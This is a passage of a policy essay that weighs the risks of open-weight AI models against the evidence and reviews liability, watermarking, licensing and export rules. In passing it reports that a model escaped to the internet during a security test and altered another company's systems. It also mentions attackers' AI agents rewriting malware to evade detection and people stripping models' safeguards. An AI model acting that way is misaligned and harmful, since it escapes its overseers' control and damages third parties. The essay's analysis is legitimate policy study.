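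The attackers did eventually lose their access, and Anthropic could pass what it had learned to the authorities. The cases can't show how many would-be attackers stayed away because they feared being seen. Anthropic found no such attacks using its more capable Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking, but its report doesn't establish whether the safeguards were the reason.

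In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the fear of being seen did much to deter attackers from misusing AI. Until June 2026, he says, attackers who wanted a highly capable AI agent had to use a company's servers, where logs could later expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because a criminal can run it privately on eight high-end chips. Saxe expects a black market in access to such models, like those for malware and stolen passwords. He would give as many defenders as possible access to the best closed models, even if some attackers get access too, rather than have governments keep them from everyone.

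Saxe doesn't measure how many attackers the logs had deterred, and the Russian group and the ShinyHunters affiliates evidently accepted the risk. But his argument exposes a problem with the evidence. Anthropic can count misuse of Claude because it runs the service, while nobody can publish the same kind of report on private copies of GLM-5.2. A shortage of recorded cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

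The Russian operation also weakens the brief's argument about downstream defenses. The group mainly got in by tricking people into approving a sign-in through their email provider's genuine login system, which requires no malware on the victim's computer. When the group did use malware, its AI agents rewrote the program until security products no longer recognized it. The operation shows that a model can help attackers get around the defenses Bommasani and colleagues were relying on, though it doesn't show that open models are worse, because the group used a closed one.

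### Disinformation and voice cloning

Bommasani and colleagues argued that the main constraint on disinformation is distribution, since false stories were already cheap to write and social media platforms decide how many people see them. Closed models can't reliably refuse requests for disinformation either, because people disagree about what counts as disinformation. In 2023 the authors knew of no evidence that open models had made society more susceptible to it.

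Anthropic now lists state propaganda institutions among the users it has cut off, which confirms that propagandists want these tools but doesn't show whether their propaganda changed anyone's mind. To challenge the brief's argument, a study would have to measure the effect on audiences and compare open models with other ways of producing the same material.

In 2023, criminals were already cloning people's voices from a few seconds of audio and using them to ask relatives for money. Bommasani and colleagues said it was unclear whether these scams worked better than ordinary ones, which Americans report by the tens of thousands each year. Tracing by closed providers might deter amateurs, but the brief presented no evidence on how often it did.

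### Biological weapons

Bommasani and colleagues argued that the "dangerous" information in models' answers about biological weapons was already available from Wikipedia and the US National Academies. They also argued that making and using a pathogen takes expertise, equipment and laboratory experience that text can't supply.

Early experiments supported the first argument. In January 2024 the research organization RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in which teams planned a fictional attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar test that month with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 slightly raised the accuracy of their answers, but the increase was not statistically significant. Both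 studies measured how much a model adds to internet access, and neither compared open models with closed ones.

OpenAI made that comparison in August 2025, before releasing its open model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers fine-tuned the model as a well-funded attacker would, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and at most slightly better in biology than existing open models. That was good evidence for releasing gpt-oss, but it doesn't show that stronger models released since then are safe.

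Two controlled studies published in 2026 bear on the second argument, and their results differ. In one, novices with language models answered difficult biology questions at a computer about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. In the other, 153 novices spent several weeks attempting laboratory work. About 5% of those with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

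Together, these findings suggest that the claim about public information no longer holds up well, while the claim about laboratory skill still has some support. That support is limited because the trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people in either laboratory group finished that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Open models also remain more likely to answer sensitive questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that safeguards were weaker, but not that anyone could use the answers to do more harm.

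### Sexual images of real people and children

Bommasani and colleagues accepted from the start that open image generators had made one kind of abuse worse. These models "substantially lower the barrier" to making sexual images of real people without their consent and images of child sexual abuse, and people had already used them to make both. They considered the safeguards on closed models relatively effective against this abuse, and thought that monitoring could deter users.

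In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, explained that open models attracted offenders because they could download everything they needed and then produce as many images as they liked offline, with no opportunity for detection. In 2025 its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 the year before.

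That total covers only what the analysts found, and it doesn't separate open models from closed ones. Better video generators, both open and closed, probably explain part of the increase. But the case against open models doesn't depend on the total, because the 2023 evidence had already shown how offenders used open models.

This harm also requires much less from a model than the other misuses do. A hacker benefits from each improvement in a model's planning and coding, and an inexperienced biologist still has to learn laboratory work. Someone making these images needs only a fairly small image generator, and the picture itself is the harm. Bommasani and colleagues left open whether governments could do more by targeting the model's developer or the sites where people share adapted models and images.

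## How liability, watermarking and licensing rules affect open developers

In the 2023 brief, Bommasani and colleagues argued that a rule that applies to every developer can burden open developers more, because they have little control over how people use their models and tend to have less money for compliance than the largest AI companies, most of which keep their models closed.

A rule can burden open developers more than closed ones and still be fair. If open release makes some harm more likely, a rule that makes it more expensive may be working as intended. The paper's argument is strongest against rules that no open developer can comply with.

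### Liability for what users do

The brief's example of a liability rule is a framework for AI legislation that US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced in September 2023. According to a summary by the law firm Akin (2023), companies developing sophisticated models would have to register with an independent oversight body, and private individuals could sue them. A closed developer can limit its exposure by refusing requests and closing accounts. By 2023 some companies had enough control over their models to promise customers protection against copyright claims. An open developer would face claims over copies it can't see, including copies that others had altered to produce illegal material.

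The usual reply is that liability makes those who create a risk bear its cost. In a statement on a related bill, Blumenthal said that AI companies should have to "take responsibility for business decisions" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*). A company that publishes weights chooses to give up control and can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards. If it never has to pay for the harm, it has less reason to test the model before release.

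But an open developer also gives away most of the benefit. It can't raise its price to cover expected claims, as a company that sells access can, so full liability could stop releases that would do more good than harm. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Congress never enacted the senators' framework, but California's legislature passed a bill based on reasonable care.

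### California's two bills

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage, or harms of similar gravity. If a violation caused injury or property damage, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, in addition to any damages.

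SB 1047's rules on fine-tuned copies mattered most to open developers. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below that amount of compute, the copy was a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. Read literally, the bill oddly counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* read it more naturally, treating a copy as a derivative until it crossed the thresholds.

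The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. This limit matters to open developers because shutting down copies held by thousands of other people seems impossible. The lawyers Meyer and Tsang warned in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* that the limits of "control" might remain unclear after a public release. They also doubted that an open developer could know how much protection against "unsafe post-training modifications" was enough.

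The tighter constraint was a ban on releasing a model if it, or a derivative, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with no exception for copies outside the developer's control. An open developer would have had to judge whether its model would be acceptably safe even after other people altered it, and could not have used a license to pass the liability on to them. This is a heavier burden than a closed developer's, but it follows from what worries critics most about open release, which is that developers can't control what others do with their models.

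SB 1047 is a weaker example of the brief's concern that compliance would overwhelm developers with little money. Meyer and Tsang reported that no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 operations by April 2024, so the bill would have covered none of the models known then. Universities and small companies could still have lost out if a company such as Meta had stopped releasing its largest models.

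Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to its thresholds based on cost and computing power, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open models, so the veto is poor evidence that their defenders had won the argument. A law that addressed his first objection could even cover more small developers.

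A year later to the day, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which relies mainly on disclosure.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some large fine-tuned versions | Above 10^26 operations, including the developer's later training |
| Main duties fall on | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
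| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed with a published report |
| Copies altered by others | Reasonable care | No specific duty |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No duty, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

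Under SB 53, releasing a model for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so open and closed developers must publish the same report. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. This duty may be less of a burden for open developers, who have fewer ways to discover what happens on other people's computers.

SB 1047 and SB 53 each contain a version of the marginal risk test. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model, and a smaller AI model could count as such a source. SB 53 excludes only information that is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that another foundation model gives them too. This addresses part of the moving-baseline problem.

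### Watermarks that users can remove

A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect in AI-generated text or images. A common method for text uses a secret rule to slightly favor certain words each time the model picks the next one. A closed developer applies this rule on its own computers, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out.

Bommasani and colleagues added that the watermarks available in 2023 did not survive changes to the model such as fine-tuning. Researchers have since tried training the watermark into the weights, so that an unaltered copy marks its output without a separate step that users could skip. Further fine-tuning can still weaken or erase these watermarks. Open developers therefore could not comply with a law that made them guarantee a mark on everything their models produce. The brief suggests tracking the origin of trustworthy content instead,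 because this needs only the cooperation of honest people.

A watermark can be useful even if it can be removed. Many people never change a model's default settings, so a built-in mark would still label much of what they make. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. It requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as far as is technically feasible, and its exemption for open-source systems does not cover this duty.

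California's AI Transparency Act relies partly on licenses. A provider with more than a million monthly users must require its licensees to keep the feature that marks output as AI-generated, and must revoke a license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. Revocation cuts off a customer who depends on the provider's servers, but a downloaded copy keeps working. A 2025 amendment also bars hosting sites, from January 2027, from knowingly offering generative systems that lack the required marks. The amendment moves some responsibility downstream, an approach that "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" favors. It could still hurt small open developers if hosting sites find it easier to remove their models than to check them.

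### Training data and the advantage of secrecy

Artists sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, over its use of public datasets that allegedly contained their work. Anyone can search published training data for their own pictures or writing, so a developer that used the same material without disclosing it is harder to sue. Bommasani and colleagues called this a perverse incentive to keep training data secret. Of the ten major developers in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, only two had released their data, and both also released their models openly.

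Copyright holders can answer that the problem is the copying, and that being honest about it doesn't entitle a developer to protection. "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" is compatible with that view, since it does not ask for immunity. It suggests that mandatory disclosure could help in some cases by removing the advantage of secrecy.

California now requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and the EU requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of theirs. But a summary gives a plaintiff less evidence than the full dataset, so developers who release their full datasets remain the easiest to sue. That risk may help explain the gaps Mozilla found in the training data information for open releases.

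### Licensing by computing power

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework also proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, as Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported. Bommasani and colleagues objected that licensing models trained using large amounts of computing power would miss the harms with the best evidence, which are sexual images of children and of nonconsenting adults.

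Stable Diffusion shows how large the mismatch is. Its developers reported using about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training:

*150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations*

Chips rarely run at full speed, so training Stable Diffusion took fewer operations than the maximum its hardware could have performed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 600 times that maximum. Even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 is about 60 times that maximum.

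The calculation isn't an argument against thresholds aimed at other dangers. Those who want to license the most powerful models are mostly worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and governments can deal with image abuse through other laws. Developers can also estimate computing power before training begins, while dangerous abilities may show up only afterward. SB 53 directs the state to favor definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. These are good reasons for using computing power to decide which models to test first, though it remains a rough guide to danger.

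### From monitoring to pre-release review

The first US government study of whether to restrict open model weights came close to the position of "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models." The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted, or to rule them out for the future. NTIA advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence, and to act if the risks grew. It suggested measuring, among other things, how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, as British and American testers now do for hacking. It also admitted that a danger might be proven only after someone had developed or released a model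 with the dangerous ability.

Just after negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act, the brief reported that open models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations appeared to be exempt. The final Act exempts qualifying open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training data. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. Meyer and Tsang observed that leading models had already reached that level when the Act took effect in August 2024. The most capable open models therefore face the same safety duties as closed ones.

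US export policy was less strict on open models than on closed ones. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule restricted exports of weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that it exempted any model whose weights were already public. The department's June 2026 order formally barred only foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's closed models, but both went offline because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Lawfare noted that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 the day after the order.

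Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had in effect created an arbitrary licensing regime. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to leading models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the resulting review program apparently leaves out open models. So far, the closest thing to licensing in the United States has burdened closed developers more than open ones, the opposite of the concern raised in the brief.

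MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown, opposes a ban on open models but wants the review to include them. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems after getting onto the internet during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt the model from the same testing.

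Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as Tse and colleagues recommend to developers. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that safety testing is pointless when users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, which is weak because the methods that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude.

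Open developers may not keep their favorable treatment. Lawfare reported that the administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, and an order making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, writes that Beijing was apparently weighing its own export limits. Any American licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into such a system.

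### Choke points after release

Bommasani and colleagues preferred policies that target downstream points a wrongdoer has to pass through whichever model they use. Examples include companies that sell synthetic DNA, social media platforms and sites that share adapted image models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that the choice of target is decisive, concluding that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints".

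Intervening at those points works better for some harms than for others. Someone making a biological weapon needs physical materials, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. Sites that host image models can remove those built for abuse, but not the copies that offenders already have. A hacker with a downloaded model needs no such supplier, so potential victims have to fix their own systems.

MacCarthy would enforce a ban on models that fail review through hosting sites and cloud companies. NTIA's findings partly support this approach, since large models tend to run in commercial data centers, which are subject to legal orders. But NTIA also noted that the French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Attackers with their own chips don't need a cloud company either. MacCarthy accepts that US law is hard to enforce against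 foreign operators and proposes cooperation with China.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the brief, developed the downstream argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months, so a government determined to stop the spread would need ever wider powers over what people may publish.

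They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures help whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed one or no AI at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the main difficulty with their position themselves, which is that resilience needs money and coordination from many institutions, and the US government has a poor record of providing either. For example, a policy that nobody carries out doesn't help a hospital that can't afford better security. They respond that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, but open developers won't wait for that before releasing their next models.

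The essay does not rule out review before release. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing low on their scale of extraordinary measures and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree with MacCarthy much more about what should follow a failed test. He would outlaw the model, while they warn that restricting open weights could lead to lasting government control over AI research.
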